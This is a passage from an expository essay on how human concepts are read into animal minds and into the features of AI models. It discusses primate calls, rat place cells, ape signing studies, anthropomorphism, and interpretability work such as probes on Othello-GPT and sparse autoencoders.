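*krak*, and not *hok*, and not *krak-oo* = a serious disturbance on the ground.

In Taï this will usually be a leopard. On Tiwai hardly anything would fit, so Schlenker and colleagues proposed that monkeys there don't make the inference. The theory and the dialect explanation fit the same recordings, but the arrival of leopards on Tiwai might make it possible to tell them apart. On Schlenker's theory, "krak" could narrow to leopards as soon as the inference became useful, while a dialect would presumably take longer to change. Although the formulas have an exact logic, "disturbance" stands for whatever Campbell's monkeys call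 about, which people still have to find out by watching them.

In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend studied wild bonobos with a different method. They made 700 recordings and noted over 300 features of the circumstances of each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They then mapped the calls, placing those used in similar circumstances close together, much as computational linguists map words according to the words that appear near them. They compared pairs of calls with the individual calls in them and found four combinations whose meaning seemed to depend on both calls. In three of these, one call appeared to modify the other, as "good" modifies "cook" in "good cook", which need not describe a good person.

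This is evidence that a combination does more than put two messages side by side, but it is weaker evidence of what the messages are. The position of a call depends on features that human observers chose to record, so two contents that go with the same recorded circumstances will have the same position. Playing the combinations to bonobos, in experiments like those Seyfarth and his colleagues ran with vervets, could distinguish some of these contents.

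### Reading a rat's position from its brain

These experiments all infer what an animal represents from its behaviour, but neuroscientists can also study a rat's sense of place by recording from its brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers who record many of these "place cells" can work out where the rat is without looking at it.

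A common way to do this uses Bayes's rule. While the rat explores, the researchers measure each cell's average firing rate *fᵢ*(*x*) at every position *x*. Later, they count how many times *nᵢ* each cell fires in a short period *t*. If the cells fire independently and at random around their average rates, the probability that the rat is at *x* is

P(*x* | *n*₁, *n*₂, …) ∝ P(*x*) × ∏ *fᵢ*(*x*)^(*nᵢ*) × exp(−*t* Σ *fᵢ*(*x*))

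Suppose one cell in a rat's brain fires 8 times a second by the feeder and once a second by the door, while another fires once a second by the feeder and 4 times a second by the door. In half a second, the first cell fires three times and the second once. If the rat was equally likely to be in either place beforehand, it is now about 17 times as likely to be by the feeder as by the door, a probability of roughly 95 per cent. With more cells, the estimate can be much finer. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded between 73 and 148 cells at once and could follow a rat's path around a box.

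The result is a pair of coordinates with a margin of error, which is more precise than anything we could learn from watching a dog dig. But the experimenters chose the coordinates, and the rat may not represent its position that way. In 1996, O'Keefe and Neil Burgess tested whether each cell stood for a fixed point in the room by moving rats between boxes of different lengths. If it did, it should have kept firing at that point. Many cells instead fired at a certain distance from one or more walls, and in a longer box some fired over a stretched area or in two separate places. Distances from walls therefore describe these cells' firing better than points on the experimenters' grid do.

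We also need to know whether the rat uses the information, since scientists can decode information from a brain even if the animal doesn't use it. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate cells that normally fire where a mouse gets a reward. The mice started licking as though they had reached that place. So the activity of these cells guides what mice do as well as reflecting where they are.

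Sometimes the decoded place is not where the animal is. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found in 2013 that before a rat set off across an arena with 36 food wells, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from the rat to the well it was about to visit. We can decode which places are involved from the sequence, but not whether the rat is remembering a route, planning one or just considering it. In an ordinary report of a thought, the verb makes that distinction. The same decoded path could fit both "the rat remembers that the food is by the wall" and "the rat intends to go to the wall".

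The word "place" may be too narrow. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues trained rats to hold down a joystick while a tone rose in pitch, and to let go when the pitch reached a certain range. Cells in the hippocampus fired at particular pitches, and some of the same cells fired at particular places when the rats explored a box. What these cells represent may depend on what the rat is doing. If so, it would be wrong to assign each cell a single meaning, however accurately we recorded its activity.

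### Differences that testing may create

Some differences in what an animal might represent would never show in its behaviour. Bennett imagines an animal that can match groups of one, two or three things in many tasks, but can handle four only when comparing groups of four with other groups. The animal may have no concept of four, or it may have the concept but something stops it from using it in other tasks. Because the second explanation includes this obstacle, both predict exactly the same behaviour. Bennett would choose the first because it is simpler, unless a wider theory of how the animal thinks gave us grounds for expecting the obstacle.

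We also shouldn't deny that an animal has a concept just because superficial cues influence its behavior, since they influence people too. Buckner cites a study in which David Landy and Robert Goldstone asked undergraduates whether equations were valid. Irrelevant details, such as the spacing between symbols, influenced the answers of even those students who were good at algebra. If reliance on superficial cues showed that a thinker lacked a concept, these students would lack the concept of equality.

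In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) argues that how indeterminate an animal's thoughts are is a question for research, and that it is "no use pontificating about it before doing the work". Experiments can sometimes test a distinction that seems to make no difference. In a jay's experience, old worms are rotten, so it is hard to see what difference it could make whether the jay thinks of them as old or as rotten. But we could teach jays that worms stay fresh in a refrigerated tray, and then see whether they returned to cold worms after five days. A jay that did would be treating age and rottenness as different things. However, it might have learned to do so from the refrigerated tray, so we would still not know whether it told them apart before the training.

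## How does human structure get read into other minds?

An experimenter who asks whether a jay thinks of worms as old or as rotten has started from two English words. There is nowhere else to start, but the jay may group its food in a way that neither word suggests. Psychologists call it anthropomorphism when people attribute human qualities to animals, usually implying that they have poor grounds for it. The term covers at least four different mistakes:

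- People may ascribe a capacity that the animal lacks. A film shows Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language, signing "me eat time eat". Someone who saw only her hands might conclude that she was talking about a future meal and so had some idea of time. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, point out that her teacher had just signed both "time" and "eat".
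- They may ascribe a concept with human boundaries. Washoe's teachers translated one of her signs as "sorry". Terrace and Bever, in *What Might Be Learned from Studying Language in the Chimpanzee?*, compare it with the sign "hug", which a young chimpanzee called Nim sometimes made after biting someone too hard. They suggest that both signs were requests for reassurance. A chimpanzee can want reassurance without thinking that it has done wrong.
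- They may draw sharper distinctions than the animal does. Nim would sign "Nim banana" when a teacher was about to give him a banana. He could have meant that Nim would eat the banana, that it was for Nim, or that it was Nim's. Terrace's team had no clear basis for choosing, and perhaps Nim did not distinguish these either.
- They may give the animal a human arrangement of beliefs, desires and plans. Bees remove dead bees from the hive. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, considers the explanation that a bee recognises that its sister is dead, believes that the corpse is a health hazard and wants to save itself. The bee may only be responding to oleic acid from the corpse.

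Dennett's warning about importing too much clarity and organisation applies mainly to the last two. An animal could have beliefs and desires without linking them as a person would.

### Moving triangles and "that" clauses

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, almost everyone described the scene in human terms, saying that the shapes were fighting or chasing one another. Heyes notes that people also attribute intentions to natural disasters and events in gambling.

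Such descriptions can still be right when we apply them to animals. The same readiness lets us see that one child is chasing another, and we are usually right about that. Heyes thinks natural selection is unlikely to have left us with a way of understanding each other that regularly deceives us, but this doesn't guarantee that we understand other species correctly. The philosopher Mike Dacey suggests that the tendency works as a quick rule of thumb for anticipating what other agents will do. Such a rule can be useful even if we often apply it when no agent is there.

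The language we use to describe animals' thoughts adds its own structure. Anyone who completes the sentence "The monkey believes that …" has to supply another sentence, with a subject, a verb and a tense, whether or not anything in the monkey corresponds to those parts. Similarly, a translator of "Nim banana" will want to add a verb or a preposition, and each choice specifies something that Nim's signs left open.

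Describing a belief in a single clause can also lead us to assume that there is a single matching item in the animal's head. Bennett points out that the behaviour that leads us to ascribe one belief might come from thousands of separate mechanisms, each linking one kind of stimulus to one response.

### What Nim signed

In the 1960s and 1970s, several research teams tried to teach apes to communicate with people. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised Washoe among people who signed to her, David Premack taught Sarah to use plastic chips as words, and Francine Patterson taught signs to a gorilla called Koko. Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Terrace and colleagues point out that somebody had just asked her "what that?", and she may have named the water and then the bird.

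Herbert Terrace's chimpanzee, Nim, lived from the age of two weeks with people who signed to him. Over about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs. He strongly favored certain orders. Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it 124 times. With verbs such as "tickle" and "hug", he put "me" or "Nim" after the verb 788 times and before it 158 times.

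Nim might simply have had a habit of putting some signs first and others last. In that case, the frequency of a pair should have followed from how often each sign took each position:

P("me eat") = P("me" comes first) × P("eat" comes second)

The researchers made 124 such predictions and compared them with what Nim had done. The correlation was 0.0036, practically zero, so separate habits for each position could not explain the order of his signs. Nim appeared to be following rules.

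Terrace then rewatched the videotapes. In a 2011 letter to The New York Review of Books, he recalled that he had already watched them many times, but had focused on Nim's hands. This time he noticed that the teachers were making the same or similar signs about a quarter of a second before Nim did.

The team transcribed three and a half hours of tape and compared Nim with children at a similar stage of language learning. When Nim signed after a teacher, 39 per cent of his utterances contained only signs the teacher had just used. Such imitations made up 18 per cent of the children's utterances, falling to 2 per cent as they grew older. The children added something to what the adult had said in 21 per cent of their utterances, compared with 7 per cent of Nim's. His teachers had often signed to him in English word order, so some of the order that Terrace had found in Nim's signing may have come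 from them.

The average length of Nim's utterances also hardly changed over 19 months, whereas children's utterances grow longer. He once produced sixteen signs in a row, but nearly all of them were "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". A child who lengthens "sit chair" to "sit daddy chair" adds information, but when Nim lengthened "play me" to "play me Nim", he added only his own name, which "me" already covered.

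In a 1981 letter to The New York Review of Books, Patterson replied that children also interrupt and imitate. In her samples, about 40 per cent of Koko's utterances were spontaneous. She also objected that Terrace had drawn conclusions about other apes from documentary films, which producers had edited and which often did not show the teacher.

Later studies gave the apes' defenders better evidence. Replying to Terrace's 2011 letter, the philosopher Peter Singer cited Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager's finding that Nim signed spontaneously much more often in conversation than in formal training. Washoe taught signs to Loulis, a young chimpanzee she had adopted, and the chimpanzees she lived with signed to each other when no people were present. Researchers also tested the bonobo Kanzi's understanding of spoken English with observers who did not know the right answers and so could not give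 them away. *Experimental Conversations* (Jensvold, 2014) reports that signing chimpanzees revised their signs, or tried new ones, to suit the person they were talking to.

All this counts heavily against the view that apes only copy their teachers, but it is weaker evidence that they make sentences. A chimpanzee could sign "hug" to another chimpanzee unprompted without knowing any rule for combining signs. Kanzi's tests come closer to testing for such rules, because understanding a request can depend on how its words fit together. Terrace's tapes removed the evidence that Nim had a grammar, but they did not prove that no ape could learn one.

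Terrace later became more sceptical, and in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* he argues that chimpanzees can't even learn words, because they sign to get rewards and never just to name things. He and Bever had earlier described how Lana, a chimpanzee who communicated through a computer keyboard, asked for the name of a box when she wanted the sweets inside it, whereas a child will ask "what that?" simply to find out. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a word, since Lana had many words if using a symbol for a thing is enough, but none if using a word also requires the child's kind of interest.

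### An inflated picture of people

Patterson's remark about children who interrupt was a complaint about the human side of the comparison. Buckner makes a more general version of this complaint in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*. He uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining a mental capacity by how well humans do while also exaggerating how well they usually do. As a result, animals fail a test that most people would also fail most of the time.

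His main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees understand other minds. Povinelli and other sceptics would credit an animal with this understanding only if it kept track of others' mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with each other. Similarly, some psychologists deny that animals have episodic memory because animals may not consciously replay the past. But human remembering is partly reconstruction, and patients with certain memory disorders report feeling that they remember events that never happened.

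Unreliable tracking does not show that an animal fails to represent something. A subordinate that flees whenever a dominant animal might be angry will often flee when the dominant animal is not angry. Because missing real anger could be fatal, the subordinate is still better off tolerating these false alarms.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that when people and animals share a mental operation, any explanation of it must apply to both. Buckner argues that if we doubt what an animal's success on a task shows, we should equally doubt what a person's success on it shows, and that we should test both under comparable conditions. The primatologist Christophe Boesch found that experiments in this field seldom meet that second requirement. Children typically interacted with members of their own species, often with a parent nearby, while captive chimpanzees interacted with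 humans.

The remedy doesn't force anyone to conclude that animals have the capacity in question. A researcher who wants to know what makes humans unusual has a good reason to study the highest levels of human performance, as Buckner accepts. He objects to calling only those levels "genuine" and then announcing that animals lack the capacity. (*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* extends the charge to comparisons between people and neural networks.)

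This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Terrace's analysis of Nim, since he compared Nim's imitations with recordings of real children. He had less evidence for his claim that children hardly ever interrupt. He relied on one study of a deaf child aged 13 months and the observations of two researchers who had filmed other children.

### How exact are human thoughts?

Human beliefs seem to vary in how exact they are, although arguments about animals often assume that people have exact beliefs, which their sentences report. An accountant who thinks that a payment is ten pounds short will look for ten pounds, not eleven, but other beliefs are much less exact.

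A woman keeps her kitchen clock ten minutes fast so that she won't miss her train. She sees that it shows 8.20 and starts to hurry, but if anyone asked her the time, she would say 8.10. Neither "She believes that it is 8.20" nor "She believes that it is 8.10" explains both her hurry and her answer. The philosopher H. H. Price used the term "half-belief" for states that guide people in some circumstances and not in others. A familiar example is the man who says that superstition is nonsense but still walks round ladders.

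We can describe the woman's state completely by saying when she hurries and what she says, but we can't sum it up in one "that" clause. Nobody would infer from this that she has no beliefs about the time, so it is hard to see why a similar difficulty should show that a dog has no beliefs about its dinner.

People also give exact reports of reasons they didn't have. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings, though the pairs were identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everybody denied that it could have mattered. The reasons they gave may have been sincere and well formed, but they were not why the shoppers chose that pair.

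Buckner cites a large body of research of this kind and warns that some people have read too much into it. The research doesn't show that people never know their own reasons. But someone who explains a chimpanzee's choice as the result of a neat chain of beliefs and desires may be using a model that is sometimes wrong about people too.

People are more likely to cite beliefs and desires when they explain their own behaviour, and background causes such as personality or culture when they explain someone else's, according to Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson's analysis of dozens of studies. Buckner suspects that sceptics about animal minds benefit from this difference, because we compare an animal, seen from outside, with ourselves as we like to describe ourselves.

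### Morgan's canon and its critics

The oldest safeguard against anthropomorphism is Morgan's canon, which Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. It is a preference for "lower" mental explanations over "higher" ones. Bennett describes a case where it seems right. A chimpanzee called Sherman made the sign for a rake to another chimpanzee, Austin. It is enough to say that Sherman wanted Austin to bring the rake, without adding that he wanted Austin to think that Sherman wanted it.

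The canon guards mainly against ascribing capacities that are absent, and it helps only when one explanation is clearly higher than the other. The three readings of "Nim banana" have no obvious ranking, so the canon gives no reason to prefer one, or to suspect that Nim didn't distinguish them. It also doesn't correct a concept's boundaries if the proposed concept and the animal's own are equally simple.

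Even there, its critics object that "lower" has meant too many things. Researchers have used it to contrast reflexes with conscious thought, perception with reasoning, and associative learning with everything else. In associative learning, an animal learns to link one event with another, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food. Some favor associative explanations, arguing that nearly all animals learn this way. But if researchers choose the associative explanation whenever the evidence is unclear, associative learning will look more widespread than it is, which will then seem to justify the choice.

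Morgan himself may have intended a more modest rule. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that readers often mistake the canon for a ban on every mental explanation that has a behaviourist rival. Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich point out that Morgan rejected simplicity as a guide and wanted explanations to fit what we know about how minds evolved. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a version that applies only where scientists already know that a species has the simpler capacity. That version is easier to defend, since any good experimenter would want to test whether that capacity explains the behaviour.

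### When to stop using mental terms

Heyes complained in 1987 that two leading advocates of describing animals in mental terms gave researchers no workable rule for when to avoid doing so. One was Donald Griffin, a biologist who thought many kinds of animals might be conscious. He cited caddis fly larvae, which build cases from pieces of leaf. If someone cuts the front of a case smooth, the larva cuts pieces of a new shape and restores the staggered edge. Griffin thought this suggested intention. Heyes objected that Griffin counted any resemblance to conscious human activity as evidence, although Heider and Simmel had shown how easily people see such resemblances.

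The other was Dennett, whose advice Heyes found inconsistent. He recommended the intentional stance for systems that selection had designed well, but also treated it as a last resort for when simpler explanations fail. Bees that clear out corpses meet the first condition but not the second, because their behavior has a simpler explanation in terms of oleic acid. Dennett preferred that explanation, but Heyes couldn't find a general principle behind his choice.

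Bennett's unity condition supplies much of what she asked for. Corpse removal fails the condition if one chemical triggers the behaviour every time, because there would then be no separate episodes for a belief to unite. One chemical evidently does trigger it in ants, since the biologist E. O. Wilson found in the 1950s that they would carry live nestmates to the refuse pile if he had dabbed them with oleic acid. The caddis larva is harder to judge. One kind of repair might have one trigger, but Griffin's suggestion would be stronger if the larva mended many kinds of damage by different means that had only an intact case as their common result.

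### Mistakes and awkward words

Mistakes can help show the boundaries of an animal's concept, as the capuchins' confusion over red patches did. If Nim had signed "hug" after a stranger startled him, a teacher who took the sign to mean "sorry" would have recorded an error, though the sign would have been correct if it meant "reassure me". A researcher who dismisses odd uses as slips may be discarding the best evidence about what the animal means.

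Terrace's team also used errors as evidence of structure. Children go through phases of repeating the same kind of mistake, such as "goed" for "went", which suggests that they are trying out a rule. Terrace and Bever could not apply this test to Lana because nobody had published a full record of what she typed. Without knowing how often her sequences went wrong, and in what ways, they could not judge whether her apparent sentences were evidence of structure.

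Another precaution is to avoid familiar words. In 1981 the anthropologist S. L. Washburn objected, in The New York Review of Books, that calling apes' gestures "words" and their sequences "syntax" made apes seem more like people than they are. Heyes defends awkward vocabulary with an old experiment. People who had to build a pendulum were slow to see that a pair of pliers could serve as the weight, until the experimenter labelled the pliers "HEAVY OBJECT". She thinks clumsy terms can similarly remind us of what an animal is like, for example that it sees badly, smells well and has no hands. Psychologists once assumed that even nearly blind rodents must learn from each other by watching.

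But an unfamiliar term can be as vague as the word it replaces. Buckner complains that sceptics use "behaviour-reading" so loosely that it could explain almost any result after the event. Hedges such as "episodic-like" are similarly vague, since they don't specify what the jay remembers. Ordinary words can also be useful at the start of research. Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne collected reports of "deception" in primates, which researchers could then analyse to refine the category.

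### The opposite error

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for a refusal to see human-like traits in animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. He complained that scientists described a tickled ape's laughter as "vocalized panting". That phrase avoids assuming that the ape is amused, but it also hides a likeness that might be worth studying. De Waal thought that researchers should treat their first impressions of such likenesses as hypotheses rather than findings, and test them against what they know of the species. The psychologist Clive Wynne rejects even this careful anthropomorphism as a pre-scientific notion that researchers studying animal minds should abandon.

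Dacey treats everyday anthropomorphism as a bias that psychologists can study like any other. It doesn't always mislead, and when it does, it can make us underestimate animals as well as overestimate them. One of his suggestions, borrowed from research on social prejudice, is that before judging a study, scientists might imagine creatures that people seldom credit with minds, such as insects, behaving intelligently. This might weaken an automatic reaction, but it couldn't show how intelligent a particular insect is.

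A default against human-like capacities is a poor match for the null hypothesis in statistics, though some researchers defend it by that comparison. Scientists keep a null hypothesis until the data give them reason to reject it, but it usually states only that some variable makes no difference, and a test measures how surprising the data would be if that were so. "The chimpanzee is only using associations" is a substantive claim about how a mind works, and it needs evidence of its own. In discussing episodic memory, *Morgan's canon is not evidence* questions whether the canon is a suitable foundation for theories of supposedly human traits. If we decline to credit animals with a capacity until someone proves it, we can't cite that caution as evidence that only people have it.

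*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* argues that the field gains most when some researchers favour human-like explanations and others resist them, so that their biases compete. Dacey's *Evidence in Default* (2023) argues against treating any theory as the default, because doing so turns every choice between theories into a decision about whether to reject the favoured one, which distorts how scientists weigh evidence. His *Seven Challenges for the Science of Animal Minds* (2025) recommends being modest about each piece of evidence and judging by all of it together.

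Suppose we initially think an animal is four times as likely to lack a capacity as to have it. Five independent studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the animal has the capacity. No single study overcomes the initial doubt, so someone who considers each one separately will never reject the default assumption that the animal lacks the capacity. Together, however, the studies multiply the odds that the animal has it by 2⁵, or 32, raising them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent.

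It matters whether the studies are independent. If all five share one flaw, they may provide no more evidence than one study, in which case the probability rises only to 33 per cent. Nim's 19,000 combinations looked like a great deal of evidence until the tapes showed that his teachers might have prompted a large share of them.

Initial doubt about human-like capacities need not be a bias if it rests on what we know about the species. It becomes one when researchers keep it whatever the results, or apply it only to animals. There is a different reason to doubt that animals have exactly our concepts. A dog could group the things it digs up in many ways, and only one of them matches the English word "bone" exactly. We should therefore expect the dog's grouping to differ from ours somewhere, but we should not assume that it is cruder.

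## Do human words fit the features found inside AI models?

Researchers can record every number an AI model computes, run the model again on the same input, and change one of the numbers to see what happens, none of which anyone can do with a dog. But they still describe what they find in English. When they label part of a model's activity "sentiment" or "legal language", the label may fit no better than "bone" fits a dog's thought about what it is digging up.

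### From numbers to names

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then revises the list in a series of steps called layers, and uses the final version to predict the next token. Researchers call the numbers at any layer "activations". In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each token has 2,304 activations per layer. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features, which are patterns across many activations. Researchers often picture a feature as a direction in a space with one dimension for each activation.

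If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can use a probe. They choose a question with known answers, such as whether a sentence is true, and collect the model's activations for many examples. They then train a small program to work out the answer from the activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*

Here the *x*s are the activations, and the probe outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. The weights *w* define a direction, which researchers name after the question. The human concept is built in from the start, because the probe can only address the question they chose.

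A sparse autoencoder needs no such question. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *zₘ***d***ₘ*

The **d**s are the directions, and the *z*s measure how strongly each one is active. Nearly all the *z*s are zero for any given token. Nobody specifies which features the autoencoder should find, but people choose the text, the dictionary size and how many directions can be active at once. They also hope for what *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes as a one-to-one match between features and interpretable concepts.

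The autoencoder produces features without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what these passages have in common. Because the description is in English, it will favour whatever English can express briefly.

### Black and white, mine and yours

A network trained on the board game Othello provides an unusually clear case of a human category that fitted badly. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so discs keep changing colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only the names of the squares played, in order, and nobody told it that there was a board or that discs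 had colours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. It did almost as well when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not just memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. More complicated, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

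Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the question. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| Kind of probe | Categories | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

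A little algebra shows how the wrong categories can make a simple code look complicated. Let *m* be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let *p* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* × *p* is +1, and white when it is −1. Suppose the network stores *m* and *p* but not their product. To recover the colour, a linear probe would need weights *a*, *b* and *k* that satisfy all four of these conditions:

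*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 (mine, black to move)

−*a* − *b* + *k* > 0 (yours, white to move)

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 (mine, white to move)

−*a* + *b* + *k* < 0 (yours, black to move)

Adding the first two gives 2*k* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*k* < 0, so no such weights exist. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself and so recover the colours, but this success hides that the network did not need them.

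Using the human category therefore obscured both how simple the code was and why it was useful. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that represents each disc as the current player's or the opponent's can use one set of rules for every move. Li and colleagues were right that the network kept track of the board. In the terms used for reports of belief, they had identified what the network represented but misdescribed how it represented it.

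Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used this code. They added the "mine" direction to the activations for a square that held one of the opponent's discs, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they changed nothing. They also found parts of the network that gather information only from one player's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same gap in accuracy, and notes that most people would picture the board in black and white. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), language models trained on chess games show the same pattern. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers checked for a second copy of the code by erasing the probe's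 directions and training a new linear probe. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, no better than chance.

"Mine" is also a human word, and it implies ownership, though Othello-GPT owns no discs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the more neutral labels "current" and "opponent", but even these may be too specific, because the code might simply alternate from move to move rather than follow the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues counted black discs as "mine" on odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" on even-numbered ones. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and after that the odd-numbered moves are no longer black's, so games with a pass could show which of the two the code does. The paper adds that a separate probe for each square misses some of the structure, because squares and colours are distinct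 concepts in Othello.

The board representation also doesn't explain everything the network does. From about halfway through a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read off the whole board. It may use a shortcut when the board is crowded, although editing the board representation late in the game still changes its predictions.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate a wider lesson about "projecting our preconceptions" with an imagined model that calculates the force of gravity between two objects and contains a number equal to the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may depend on the observer. But we can also look at how the rest of the model uses the number. Newton's law divides by the squared distance, so if later steps use the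 number directly, "squared distance" describes its role better.

### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe can also succeed because the answer was easy to get from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a "floor", the accuracy that a simple program achieves without seeing the model's activations. The measure is the share of the possible improvement over the floor that the probe achieves:

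(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg's simple program recorded who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. It correctly labelled squares as black, white or empty 80 per cent of the time. The linear probe for those categories scored 74 per cent, so its share of the possible improvement over this baseline is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.30. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieved 92 per cent of the possible improvement over a similar baseline.

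Garg's results for language models are mixed. Researchers had reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chat model's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A program that only counted words and phrases in the conversation scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations had been written to make these facts obvious, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the model has a representation of its users, though it may still have one.

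Probes for truth did better. When researchers trained probes on statements about which number is larger and tested them on statements about Spanish translations, the probes were right up to 97 per cent of the time. A program that learned only from the wording scored 49 per cent. So the direction the probes found tracks more than wording, and "true" is a reasonable first label for it. But a correct translation is also the one found in most textbooks, so "widely accepted" fits these results too. To tell which label fits better, we would need to test the probes on true statements that most people reject.

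### Does the label predict the feature?

An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models write the labels and test them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a typical test. A language model writes a description of a feature or unit from the passages that activate it most. Using only this description, the model then guesses which 10 of 20 new passages activate that feature or unit. Random guessing would score 0.5. Units in a network designed to be easy to interpret scored 0.87 on average, and those in a small ordinary network scored 0.57.

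How well a label scores depends on which text fragments the test uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the test used only randomly chosen fragments than when it also included those that activated the feature most strongly. A label may describe what activates a feature most strongly but miss what the feature does the rest of the time.

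A short label can also conceal how features divide up the world. Paulo and Belrose (2025) review two such effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones, so the number of concepts researchers find depends partly on the dictionary size they chose. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because another feature responds to that word. The label "starts with L" is then wrong about "lion". An accurate label would have to list the exceptions, much as Stich's imagined psychologists had to list the properties of whatever Fido treats as a bone.

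### Training the autoencoder again

If an autoencoder discovers the model's own concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting values, and counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a closely matching one. The pairs shared 42 per cent of about 33,000 features on a small model, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 on the larger Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in no other.

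Some of the unshared features had excellent labels. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87, but its nearest match in the other autoencoder concerned letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap than Paulo and Belrose had. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an old and small language model, and a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75 per cent of the time on average. Their dictionaries had only about 16,000 features each, which may explain much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries. Many features came back almost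 every time, but a smaller group hardly ever did.

Removing the stable features made the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones did little harm. The labels of unstable features mentioned fragments of words far more often than those of stable features, which more often described phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 correctly identified whether a feature was stable or unstable from its label alone 88 per cent of the time.

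Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in each autoencoder, so they were not simply noise. But each autoencoder divided that region differently, as two surveyors might map one field using axes that point in different directions. The surveyors' coordinates would differ, but neither set would be more correct. If part of a model's activity is like this, we can describe the region accurately, but there may be no fact about which directions within it are the right ones to name.

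### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A harder test of automatic labeling is to try it on a network that has learned no concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned numbers in several language models with random ones, trained autoencoders on the resulting models, and had a language model write and test labels as usual. In many cases, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control test that kept the trained model but gave it new random numbers for a word each time it appeared.

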